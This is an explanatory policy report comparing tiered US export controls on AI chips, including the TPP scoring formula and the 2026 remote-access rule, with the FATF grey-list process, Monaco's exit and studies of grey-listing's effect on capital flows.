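# Trusted-country status and access to AI chips: lessons from the FATF grey list, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the US Visa Waiver Program

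## What tiered access to AI compute means

Tiered access to AI compute is a policy under which a government sorts other countries into groups and sets different terms for each group to obtain advanced AI chips. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it is in data centres that hold thousands of specialised processors. Buyers in the top tier may order the chips freely, those in a middle tier need the exporting government's permission, and those in the lowest tier can expect a refusal.

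Governments sorted countries in this way long before AI. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of jurisdictions that have weaknesses to fix and are monitored more closely. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that limit exports of missile technology. The US Visa Waiver Program gives selected countries a trusted status, meaning easier access than the default, by letting their citizens visit without a visa. The leading example for AI chips comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that sorted countries worldwide into three tiers, but it never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule and added five countries to those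 that need permission. It is still an open question whether such sorting could be based on published safety tests instead of alliances and bargaining alone.

An "advanced SI semiconductor" in a Commerce Department rule is an AI chip. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December.

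### Why chips are the point of control

Access to chips is easier to restrict than access to trained models, data sets or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and the others are files, which are hard to keep from anyone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rests the case for regulating compute on four properties. Large-scale AI needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, computing power is easy to measure and report, and a few firms dominate key steps of the supply chain, including chip design and fabrication. Governments can use these properties to learn who develops advanced AI and to influence who builds which systems and when.

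Large AI clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (IFP, 2025), a think-tank report on older Nvidia chips, puts the Colossus fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI at 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025. Nvidia rates one H100 at up to 700 watts, so the H100s alone could draw about 105 megawatts before cooling.

Few countries can make such chips. IFP expected China's output of AI chips to reach 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026, provided that the US and its allies kept up their controls on chipmaking equipment. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, used very generous production figures for the Chinese company Huawei and still estimated that it would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2 per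 cent in 2027. Both are forecasts by authors who argue against loosening the controls, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the forecasts were off by a good deal.

US export controls also cover chips made abroad, such as the H100, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the controls apply to foreign-made items that are the product of certain American software or technology. Another provision covers foreign goods with more than a set share of American content. The law firm Steptoe notes that US jurisdiction over an item continues wherever it goes in the world, even when no American takes part in the deal.

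This reach may undermine itself. In the consultation behind the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter warned that wider jurisdiction gives foreign firms a reason to design American content out of their products. BIS refused to narrow the rules but said it would watch for signs of such a shift. The leverage lasts only while buyers have no alternative suppliers, so those estimates of Chinese output matter a great deal.

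### Licences, diversion and remote access

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the US system, the licence requirement determines whether an exporter must apply, and the review policy determines whether BIS presumes approval, presumes refusal, or weighs each case. BIS can change one without the other. In January 2026 it kept requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China but changed the review policy to case-by-case for chips below certain limits. Licence exceptions let an exporter skip the application when a shipment meets stated conditions.

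US export controls sort countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the "countries of concern" are D:5 plus Macau. In 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of American partners. The rules therefore already had a kind of tiering before anyone proposed a worldwide system.

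A licence covers a declared buyer and a declared use. Diversion means passing goods on to a buyer or use that the exporting government has forbidden. For example, a dealer in a permitted country might order a rack of servers and then ship it to a forbidden country. The US rules therefore cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country as well as the first shipment. Sellers are responsible for much of the work of detecting diversion. An exporter who sends chips with "knowledge" of a forbidden use breaks the rules, and Steptoe explains that knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. In May 2025 BIS gave sellers a list of eleven warning signs. American prosecutors have also brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100s and H200s into China.

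Remote access lets a company from a country of concern use AI chips without smuggling them. The company rents time over the internet on chips that a data centre in a third country bought lawfully, even though BIS would not have let anyone ship those chips freely to the company itself. A commenter described this gap to BIS in the 2023 consultation, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

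BIS acted three years later, in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under this rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern. BIS still regulates the rental business through the chip, by controlling its export or a later change in its use. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

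### How the rules measure a chip

"Significant" has a number attached, and so does "advanced". Both use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in its 2023 rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and neural network computation consists largely of such steps. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' data sheets already count that way, so the score equals the advertised operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed. A chip that handles several number lengths gets its highest score.

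Many data sheets quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, with nothing skipped, so these figures overstate the speed that counts under its rules. Nvidia's headline figures for the SXM version of the H100 assume sparsity and are twice the dense ones.

| Number format | Advertised speed, with sparsity (trillion operations per second) | Dense speed | Bits | TPP |
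|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |

Two other figures confirm the halving. Nvidia's technical description of the chip lists one exaFLOP (a million trillion operations per second) of "FP8 sparse" compute for 256 linked H100s, and 256 times 3,958 trillion is just over that. IFP uses 1,979 trillion as the ordinary FP8 speed. An H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, compared with almost 32,000 without the halving. The slower NVL version has a TPP of about 13,400.

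Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence for restricted destinations if it was rated at or above 4,800 TPP, or at or above 1,600 TPP with high enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. The H100's rating is more than three times the higher threshold and almost ten times the lower one. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the remote-access control of November 2026 applies above 12,000,000 TPP, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 760 H100s, well under one per cent of the Colossus fleet of mid-2025.

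TPP is a rough way to compare chips of different generations. Nvidia's newer GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 5,000 trillion on 8-bit ones. Its official TPP is 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100, so 200 GB300s reach the remote-access threshold. At 8 bits, though, it is only 2.5 times as fast as an H100. IFP reported at the end of 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the 4-bit hardware to speed up training. A TPP limit may therefore restrict new chips sooner than their practical advantage justifies, but the mismatch will shrink as developers learn to train with shorter numbers.

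### Three dangers that people run together

BIS justified the November 2026 rule with a list of harms: better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". Most of these concern a hostile state. People who argue about chips also raise at least two other fears, and a country that looks safe on one count can look alarming on another.

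The oldest worry is that a rival state gains military power. This risk depends on how much compute the rival ends up with, wherever the machines are. IFP estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would, and that unlimited sales of the H200 could shrink this lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Third countries matter to this risk mainly as routes through which the rival could obtain compute.

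Theft and misuse of models are separate risks. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief might be a government, a criminal gang or an employee. The host country affects these risks through the security of its data centres and how carefully operators vet their customers. BIS introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced models in its January 2025 rule but never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the controls.

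Another risk is dangerous AI development without oversight. A developer with no hostile intent may build a system it cannot control while no authority is watching. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was referring to this risk when he recently warned, as quoted by Giella, about "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human limits. Such an accident could happen as easily in an allied country as in a hostile one. The risk depends on whether the host government knows about very large training runs and has the power to stop them. BIS did not include this risk in its list of harms.

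An ally with lax data-centre security poses little military risk but a serious risk of theft. A non-aligned country with strict inspectors might pose a serious military risk but little risk of theft. Anyone who ranks countries on a single scale of "trust" has to choose which risk the scale measures, or the ranking will implicitly average the two.

### Safety-relevant and geopolitical criteria

Some of the criteria a government applies to a country are safety-relevant, meaning they test something the country does that changes the risk of severe harm from compute on its territory. Examples are whether the authorities let inspectors enter a data centre and count its chips against the export papers, and whether operators must find out who is behind a customer before renting out a large cluster.

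A geopolitical criterion is based on a country's alliances, trade terms or investments, whatever their effect on that risk. For example, an exporting government may consider whether a country is a military ally or has promised to invest in the exporter's economy. It can have good reasons to do so, and these factors may go along with safety, since allies tend to share intelligence and help with each other's investigations. But a new investment pledge does not change where the chips are or how well they are secured.

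The stated reason for a decision does not settle which kind of criterion lies behind it. In November 2026, BIS put five countries under a licence requirement because they present, in its words, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion is a serious safety concern, but only the evidence behind the list can show whether the list is based on measured diversion. BIS also exempted buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. That exemption might reflect a real difference in how well American authorities can supervise a buyer, or it might simply favour American firms.

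### Four questions to put to any such regime

Regimes as different as a money-laundering list and a visa programme become comparable once one asks the same things of each.

1. Who writes the test? It may be the government that also makes the decision, a club of states or an independent body, and the text may be public or secret.
2. Who measures? The country may report on itself, its peers may inspect it, or the deciding government may rely on its own intelligence.
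3. What follows from a result? A failing score can trigger a fixed consequence, or merely give officials a reason to act if they wish.
4. How does a country get out? A published list of steps gives it something to work towards. Without one, it has to negotiate.

The control on chips themselves is unusually clear. BIS wrote and published the formula for scoring them. The manufacturer in effect does the measuring, since BIS uses the highest speed in the maker's own brochure. A chip that scores above the threshold requires a licence. Manufacturers can avoid this by designing a weaker chip, as Nvidia did with the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100 made specifically to stay within the thresholds. IFP's figure of 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives the H20 a TPP of 2,368, just short of the 2,400 at which one of the 2023 limits began.

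Published limits encourage companies to design chips that fall just within them, and officials dislike this. The H20 was designed that way, but by the end of 2025 it still needed a licence for China, and the US government had approved only limited quantities. The government had published its numerical test in full, yet was not bound by it when it disliked the result. This matters more to a country than to a chip designer, because a country cannot change as quickly as a company can redesign a chip. The reforms that would earn it a better tier may take years of legislation and spending before anyone assesses them.

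## How a country gets on and off the FATF grey list

The FATF publishes the criteria that can put a country on its grey list and the steps for getting off it. Its standards cover money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Regional sister bodies apply the same standards, and the FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the whole network. Delegates meet in plenary every February, June and October and decide by consensus.

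The FATF (2022) publishes its procedures for evaluating and listing countries online. It wrote them for a round of evaluations that began in 2024 and last amended them in June 2026. An October 2024 amendment changed which countries the FATF considers first for listing, and the text it issued then (FATF, 2024) gives the thresholds, deadlines and voting rules in full.

### Peers grade the laws and the results separately

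The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other governments grade a country's system on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they check whether the laws, regulations and institutions required by each of the FATF's 40 recommendations exist and are in force. They rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each recommendation. For effectiveness, they judge how far the system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", which cover matters such as supervising banks and prosecuting launderers, and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. A law that makes money laundering a crime earns technical credit even if no prosecutor has ever used it, but the lack of prosecutions counts against the country under effectiveness.

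Under the version of the rules that the FATF (2022) circulated before the round began, the country has to show that it meets the standards and that its system works. A ministry that keeps no statistics on seized assets can't expect assessors to assume that it seizes them effectively.

Other governments then argue over the draft report. Outside reviewers check it for quality and consistency with earlier reports, but they cannot change it. The assessors meet the country face to face at least nine weeks before the plenary, and every delegation receives the draft six weeks before. A working group narrows the disputes to five to seven issues, and the plenary spends three to four hours on each country. The plenary can order a change to the text only by consensus, so a government that dislikes its ratings has to persuade the whole plenary. The regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank also carry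 out evaluations, and the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* sets out the core steps they should share.

This process takes years. The FATF aims to leave five to eleven years between evaluations of a country, and it plans to finish the current round in six. According to the FATF's *Vietnam* page, the evaluation report that preceded Vietnam's listing described measures in place in November 2019. The FATF posted the report in February 2022 and put Vietnam on the grey list in June 2023, about three and a half years after the date of the evidence.

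### Four numerical tests

After the plenary adopts a report, most countries go into one of two kinds of follow-up. In regular follow-up, the country reports on its own progress after three years. In enhanced follow-up, experts from other governments analyse that progress. The weakest performers go instead to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that runs the grey-list process. The plenary refers a country to the review group if it meets any one of these tests:

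1. It has 15 or more poor technical ratings, meaning partially compliant or non-compliant.
2. It has poor ratings on 3 or more of recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20.
3. It has low or moderate effectiveness on 9 or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least 2 of them low.
4. It has low effectiveness on 6 or more outcomes.

The six recommendations identified by number are the core of the system. Numbers 3 and 5 require a country to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, and number 6 requires it to freeze terrorists' assets. The other three require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

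Ardenia, an invented country, has spent years rewriting its laws but has done very little to enforce them. The assessors rate it compliant on 14 recommendations, largely compliant on 18, partially compliant on 6 and non-compliant on 2. The eight poor ratings include two on core recommendations, 6 and 20. Inspectors rarely visit estate agents, prosecutors bring few cases and courts confiscate little, so only two outcomes are rated substantial, while seven are moderate and two are low. The table compares Ardenia's ratings with Australia's from the FATF's 2024 follow-up.

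| What the FATF counts | Referral at | Ardenia (invented) | Australia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor technical ratings, out of 40 | 15 or more | 8 | 10 |
| Poor ratings on the six core recommendations | 3 or more | 2 | 0 |
| Low or moderate outcomes, out of 11 | 9 or more, at least 2 low | 9, of which 2 low | 6, none low |
| Low outcomes | 6 or more | 2 | 0 |

Ardenia has fewer poor technical ratings than Australia, but the FATF would refer Ardenia and not Australia, solely because of Ardenia's nine weak outcomes. Ardenia would have avoided referral if the assessors had raised one of those nine to substantial, or one of the two low ratings to moderate.

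Because the thresholds are fixed counts, a country can fall short of them despite having worse ratings overall than one that meets them. If each outcome is scored 0 for low, 1 for moderate, 2 for substantial and 3 for high, Ardenia totals 11 points. A neighbour with ten moderate ratings and one low totals 10, but falls short of the threshold because it has only one low rating. Another, with three substantial, three moderate and five low, totals 9 and also falls short, because eight weak outcomes and five low ratings are too few. Both neighbours would still go into enhanced follow-up, for which one low rating is enough. Australia would too, because one non-compliant rating is also enough and it has four.

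Any member of the FATF or of a regional body may also nominate a country whose evaluation scores don't trigger a review, if the member has "direct and specific knowledge" of a serious problem. The country may face threats that would probably lead to a referral if assessors looked, have laws that depart from important parts of the standards, have got worse since its evaluation, or consistently fail to help other countries with their cases. The nomination must reach the FATF in writing at least a month before the review group meets, with reasons and supporting evidence such as concrete cases. If the plenary agrees, the country goes straight into active review without the year's grace that other countries get. This route depends much more on judgement than the score-based one, and a government could use it to retaliate against another, but the plenary has to agree by consensus. Countries that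 stay out of the network altogether or delay publication of their evaluation reports also face review.

### The October 2024 change

Until recently, many poor countries with small financial systems met the tests for review. The FATF (2024) announced on 17 October that it would give priority for active review to three groups: its own members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), and countries with financial sectors above USD 10 billion. It measures the financial sector by broad money, roughly the cash and bank deposits in an economy.

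A country that meets a referral test but belongs to none of these groups goes into a pool. Its regional body follows its progress, and the review group checks each year whether it now meets the criteria for active review. The review group may also move a country from the pool into active review at any time. If Ardenia were a middle-income country outside the FATF with broad money of USD 14 billion, it would go into active review. With the same ratings but broad money of USD 6 billion, it would wait in the pool. Monaco, which is rich and has many banks, would still be a priority under the new criteria.

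Least developed countries, a category defined by the United Nations, can also have two years of observation instead of one if they enter active review. The FATF expected the whole change to cut the number of low-capacity countries on the list by as much as half over the coming round, but it did not give a number of countries.

The announcement and the October 2024 procedures differ on a point that could affect that forecast. According to the announcement, the FATF will not give priority to a least developed country unless it agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Under the procedures, a least developed country with more than USD 10 billion in broad money goes into the pool unless the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. Because the FATF works by consensus, a divided group would leave the country out of active review under the first wording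 and put it in under the second.

Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the new criteria apply only to the new round, and the FATF (2025) adopted the first two of its own evaluations in that round in October 2025. If either country failed a test, its observation year would end in October 2026, and the FATF could list it no earlier than the February 2027 plenary.

### From referral to the public list

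Referral starts an observation period, normally 12 months, in which the country works through a short roadmap of key actions drawn from its evaluation. A joint group of officials, organised by region, then rates each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. "Largely addressed" means that only minor improvements remain, and it counts as a pass. If every action passes, the country leaves the process without being grey-listed.

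One unfinished item is enough to keep a country on the grey list. The FATF listed Kuwait in February 2026 with an action plan of only three items, while crediting it with significant progress on the vast majority of its recommended actions. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq were added in June 2026 with nine items each. The public list puts all three countries in the same category, and the difference appears only in the individual statements.

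If a country still has work to do, the joint group consults its government and writes an action plan with a deadline for each item. The FATF then asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to the plan, and the country goes on the grey list once the plenary adopts the plan. Governments therefore agree to their own listing, knowing that refusal leads to the blacklist.

The grey list carries no formal penalty. In its June 2026 statement, the FATF (2026) asked governments to consider the information in their own risk analysis. It did not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from listed countries, and it warned against cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks and investors may still react more strongly than the FATF asks.

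The country then reports on its progress, normally at every second plenary, or about every eight months. If it misses its deadlines on most of the plan, it has to report at every plenary. About a year after the political commitment, the review group also judges the country's overall progress. It may find this insufficient if the country has missed the deadlines for most of its actions or has stopped cooperating.

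The actions are much less exact than the tests that led to them. In June 2026 Kenya still had to increase money-laundering investigations and prosecutions "in line with risks", and Nepal had to demonstrate an increase in them, but neither was given a number to reach. Leaving out numbers makes sense because countries face different kinds of crime, and a quota of prosecutions would encourage police to pad the figures with trivial cases, much as chip limits encouraged manufacturers to design products that fall just inside them. But without a number, a country can't work out for itself whether it has done enough, the way Ardenia could with its ratings, and has to persuade its reviewers.

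The voting rules matter more at this stage. If the joint group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus. If the joint group, the review group and the plenary all fail to agree, the status quo stands, so a listed country stays on the list. A government that wants to leave should therefore concentrate on its joint group, because a unanimous finding in its favour is hard to overturn.

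### Monaco's way off the list

To leave the list, a country must complete its action plan and then pass an inspection. At least five members of the joint group must visit the country, normally for two days. They meet ministers, officials and private firms to check that the reforms are in place, that they will last and that the government still intends to continue them. The review group uses their report to make a decision at its next meeting.

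Monaco went through all of this in 28 months. The FATF listed it in June 2024, and the government set up a permanent secretariat that year to support the committee in charge of the reforms, according to the Monaco Government's *Anti money laundering FATF welcomes further improvements made by Monaco*. The plan covered six areas:

- a better understanding of the risks from money laundering and from income tax fraud committed abroad
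- more requests to other countries to find and seize criminal assets
- tougher penalties for firms that break the rules, including the rules on disclosing who really owns a company
- more resources for the financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious transactions, and better reports from firms
- more judges and prosecutors, and sentences that deter
- more seizures of suspected criminal property

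Almost all of these concern enforcement. They required money and staff more than legislation, and Monaco was still short of both at the start of 2026. In February 2026, the FATF told Monaco to keep working on its remaining deficiencies. Monaco Life's *Financial watchdog recognises Monaco improvements but calls for sanctions boost* reported that the country was hiring two more prosecutors at the time.

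In June 2026 the FATF made an "initial determination" that Monaco had substantially completed its plan and that a visit was warranted. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) called this a preliminary pass. The visit had not yet taken place when the government's coordinating committee met in September (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*). On 30 October the FATF took Monaco off the list. Monaco must keep working with MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that monitors it, and it stays on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries until the European Commission formally decides otherwise (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

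Three other countries left on the same day.

| Country | On the list since | Months listed | Reforms that the FATF credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | 24 | 6 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | 28 | 6 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | 36 | 10 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | 48 | 5 |

The Congo had the shortest list of reforms but took twice as long as Côte d'Ivoire, so the length of a plan is a poor predictor of how long a country will need. The Congo's reforms included appointing supervisors for entire sectors and staffing a financial intelligence unit, while Monaco was adding people to institutions it already had. A public health emergency also threatened to delay the Congo's inspection, because the rules require inspectors to travel there.

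The FATF doesn't rely on the visit alone, because two days is a short time to judge whether reforms will last. The inspectors must have followed the country throughout its time under review, and the next mutual evaluation tests the whole system again. These checks can be years apart. The FATF released Vietnam from an earlier spell of monitoring in February 2014, for example, and listed it again more than nine years later. This doesn't prove that Vietnam went backwards. Its first evaluation was in 2009, before the FATF began to grade effectiveness, so the second was harder.

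### When a country stalls

On 23 June 2023 the FATF added Croatia, Vietnam and Cameroon to the grey list. Croatia left after two years. Vietnam and Cameroon missed their deadlines, and the FATF has treated the two differently.

In June 2026 the FATF noted that all of Cameroon's deadlines had expired, credited the country with continued progress and urged it to finish as soon as possible. The FATF gave much the same message to Haiti, which has been on the list since June 2021, and acknowledged Haiti's security crisis.

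The FATF warned Vietnam for moving too slowly, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026). Vietnam had missed the deadline for completing the 17 actions in its plan. A week after the June 2026 plenary, the government issued a new national plan for meeting its commitments, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026). But in October the FATF expressed "significant concern" at Vietnam's pace and said it would consider next steps unless it saw tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by FIN-FSA, Finland's financial regulator.

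The FATF can move a grey-listed country to its blacklist, formally the list of "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", if the country makes too little progress or refuses to commit to a plan. At the blacklist's milder level, the FATF calls on governments to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions connected with the country. At the harsher level, it calls for countermeasures. Those against North Korea include closing its banks' branches abroad and ending their correspondent accounts, which banks use to make payments for one another across borders.

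Myanmar has been at the milder level since October 2022, according to Hellobanker's *FATF issues updated list of high risk and monitored jurisdictions* (2025). In May, Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) passed on the FATF's warning that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June 2026. No countermeasures followed in June. In October the FATF pressed Myanmar harder over the fraud and scam operations based there but again left the measures unchanged. The US Treasury's notice to American banks, published in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), describes Myanmar as subject to enhanced due diligence "but not countermeasures".

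In both cases the FATF had promised only to "consider" further action. A country can calculate from its ratings whether it will face referral, but it cannot calculate when the FATF will escalate. This discretion lets the FATF make allowances for a country like Haiti, where the state barely functions. It also weakens the deadlines, because governments can see that others have missed theirs and stayed on the grey list.

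Leaving the blacklist is harder than leaving the grey list. Myanmar will stay on the blacklist until it completes its full action plan. Iran has left most of its plan undone since 2016. If it ratifies and properly implements the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, the FATF will consider suspending the countermeasures, which would still leave Iran on the blacklist.

### The list after October 2026

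The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions on 19 June. Four left in October and none joined, which leaves 18:

- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya, South Sudan
- **Americas and Caribbean:** Bolivia, Haiti, Venezuela, the British Virgin Islands
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Vietnam
- **Europe:** Bosnia and Herzegovina
- **Middle East:** Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria, Yemen

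The blacklist hardly changes and still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, but countries regularly come off the grey list. At least 23 did so between October 2023 and October 2026, including the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines.

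## What grey listing does to a country, and whether it is fair

The FATF attaches no formal penalty to the grey list, yet governments rewrite laws and hire prosecutors to get off it. The usual explanation is that banks punish listed countries instead, by making it slower and more expensive to move money across their borders.

### How banks turn a list into a cost

Regulators require banks to find out who their customers are and to look harder at the risky ones, but they don't define exactly which customers are risky. Banks decide this with scoring systems, and a customer's country is one of the main inputs. Julia Morse, a political scientist, argued in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that the FATF's list suits this purpose because it is precise, credible and easy to put into a formula. Banks also have good reason to be cautious, because they lose very little revenue when they stop serving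 a small, poor country and can be fined heavily for money-laundering failures. Such fines came to almost $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered has faced $1.1 billion in fines for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

Grey listing can make international payments slower and more expensive for customers in the listed country. Computers normally process these transfers without human help. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), many banks update their risk software only when the FATF publishes its list. The software may then hold transfers involving a newly listed country until an employee checks them. Some banks go further and close the correspondent accounts they hold for the country's banks.

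The EU and the UK also draw on the FATF's lists for their own, although the FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on every grey-listed country (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). Banks in the EU must apply increased checks to transactions from countries on the EU's list, so the FATF's request to consider its findings becomes a legal duty there. In a notice of October 2026, published by Newsroom America, the US Treasury told American banks to consider the FATF's stance when they review their own policies. When Panama returned to the list, the rating agency Moody's warned that some foreign institutions might cut back their dealings with Panamanian banks.

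### How much money stays away

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when the FATF grey-lists a country, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. The estimate is a quarterly average over the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. If Ardenia, the invented country with the weak enforcement record, had a GDP of USD 40 billion a year, or USD 10 billion a quarter, it would lose about USD 760 million of inflows in an average quarter of that period.

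Their final sample covered 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing, between 2000 and 2017. The FATF had listed 28 of them. Because many other things affect capital flows, they started with 2,842 candidate control variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of the two. They used a statistical method called double-selection lasso to pick out the variables that best predicted inflows and those that best predicted listing, then estimated the effect of listing with all of these held constant. The estimated effect was 4.8 per cent when they counted only one quarter on either side of the announcement, and 8.2 per cent when they counted four. Listing episodes made up only about 0.7 per cent of the data.

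Most earlier studies found less of an effect, including Kudrle's on tax havens, Balakina and colleagues' on bank flows, and Collin and colleagues' on payments through SWIFT, the messaging network that connects banks. The exception was *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019), which found that lending by foreign banks to listed countries fell by about 15 per cent. Banks and investors punish a listed country, and its government reforms to make them stop, a process Morse calls "market enforcement".

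Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, challenged that result, which rested on only ten listed countries. Many countries lack the economic statistics that Morse used as controls, so the analysis had to drop every quarter with a gap. In the finished version of their study, Case-Ruchala and Nance left out the controls to include all 47 countries listed in the period. The fall shrank to under 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. They also found no reliable loss of foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They argue that one more list of countries changes few decisions because banks have dozens of competing lists to follow and buy detailed reports on individual customers from specialist firms.

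Lagarda and Verastegui, using data from 2000 to 2024, found an effect less than a third the size of the one in the IMF paper. They estimated that capital inflows fall by 2.3 per cent of quarterly GDP and bank inflows by 1.8 per cent. Ardenia would lose about USD 230 million of capital inflows a quarter. After adding the extra money that leaves, Lagarda and Verastegui put the total cost at about 1 per cent of annual GDP. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows come back when a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

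| Study | Countries (of which listed) | Measure | Change with listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle, 2009 | 38 tax havens | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Collin and colleagues, 2016 | All countries on SWIFT | Number of payments received | Down 7–10% |
| Balakina and colleagues, 2016 | 126 (29) | Bank inflows | No significant effect |
| Morse | 39 (10) | Lending by foreign banks | Down about 15% |
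| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 135 (47) | Lending by foreign banks | No significant effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 (28) | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 (45) | Capital inflows | Down 2.3% of quarterly GDP |

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of controls. Lagarda and Verastegui also found no significant fall in bank inflows until they added controls, notably US interest rates. That is odd, because their model already allowed for anything that affects every country in the same quarter, as US rates do. The set of countries may also have changed as they added variables, since not every country has the same data. A moderate loss still seems more likely than none, because the SWIFT study counted actual payments and found that fewer arrived. But the 7.6 per cent figure looks too high to use as a forecast.

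### Separating the list from the weakness

The FATF lists countries for weak controls, which often go with corruption, political instability and poor credit. These problems put investors off even without a listing. The effect of a listing is also hard to date. Vietnam's evaluation report was public for 16 months before the FATF listed the country, so a careful bank could have acted long before the announcement. Kida and Paetzold found that capital outflows rose a few quarters before listing, and suggest that residents know more about their country's problems than foreigners do.

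Lagarda and Verastegui tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself just before and just after publication. The FATF publishes its decisions on a fixed calendar, and a country's courts and banks change little in three months, so old weaknesses can't easily explain a sudden drop. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP. This estimate covers only the effect of publication, not what investors did in advance, so it probably understates the effect of the whole process. It could also include the effect of some other event in the same quarter. They tested for this by reassigning the listings to other dates, but only to other quarters in which the FATF issued statements.

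### Countries do pass the laws

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger than the evidence that it affects flows of money. Morse said in the UCLA talk that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and that more than 100 did about six years later. The FATF began publishing its current kind of list in February 2010. Five years after listing, almost every listed country had such a law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed, moved more slowly than some listed countries.

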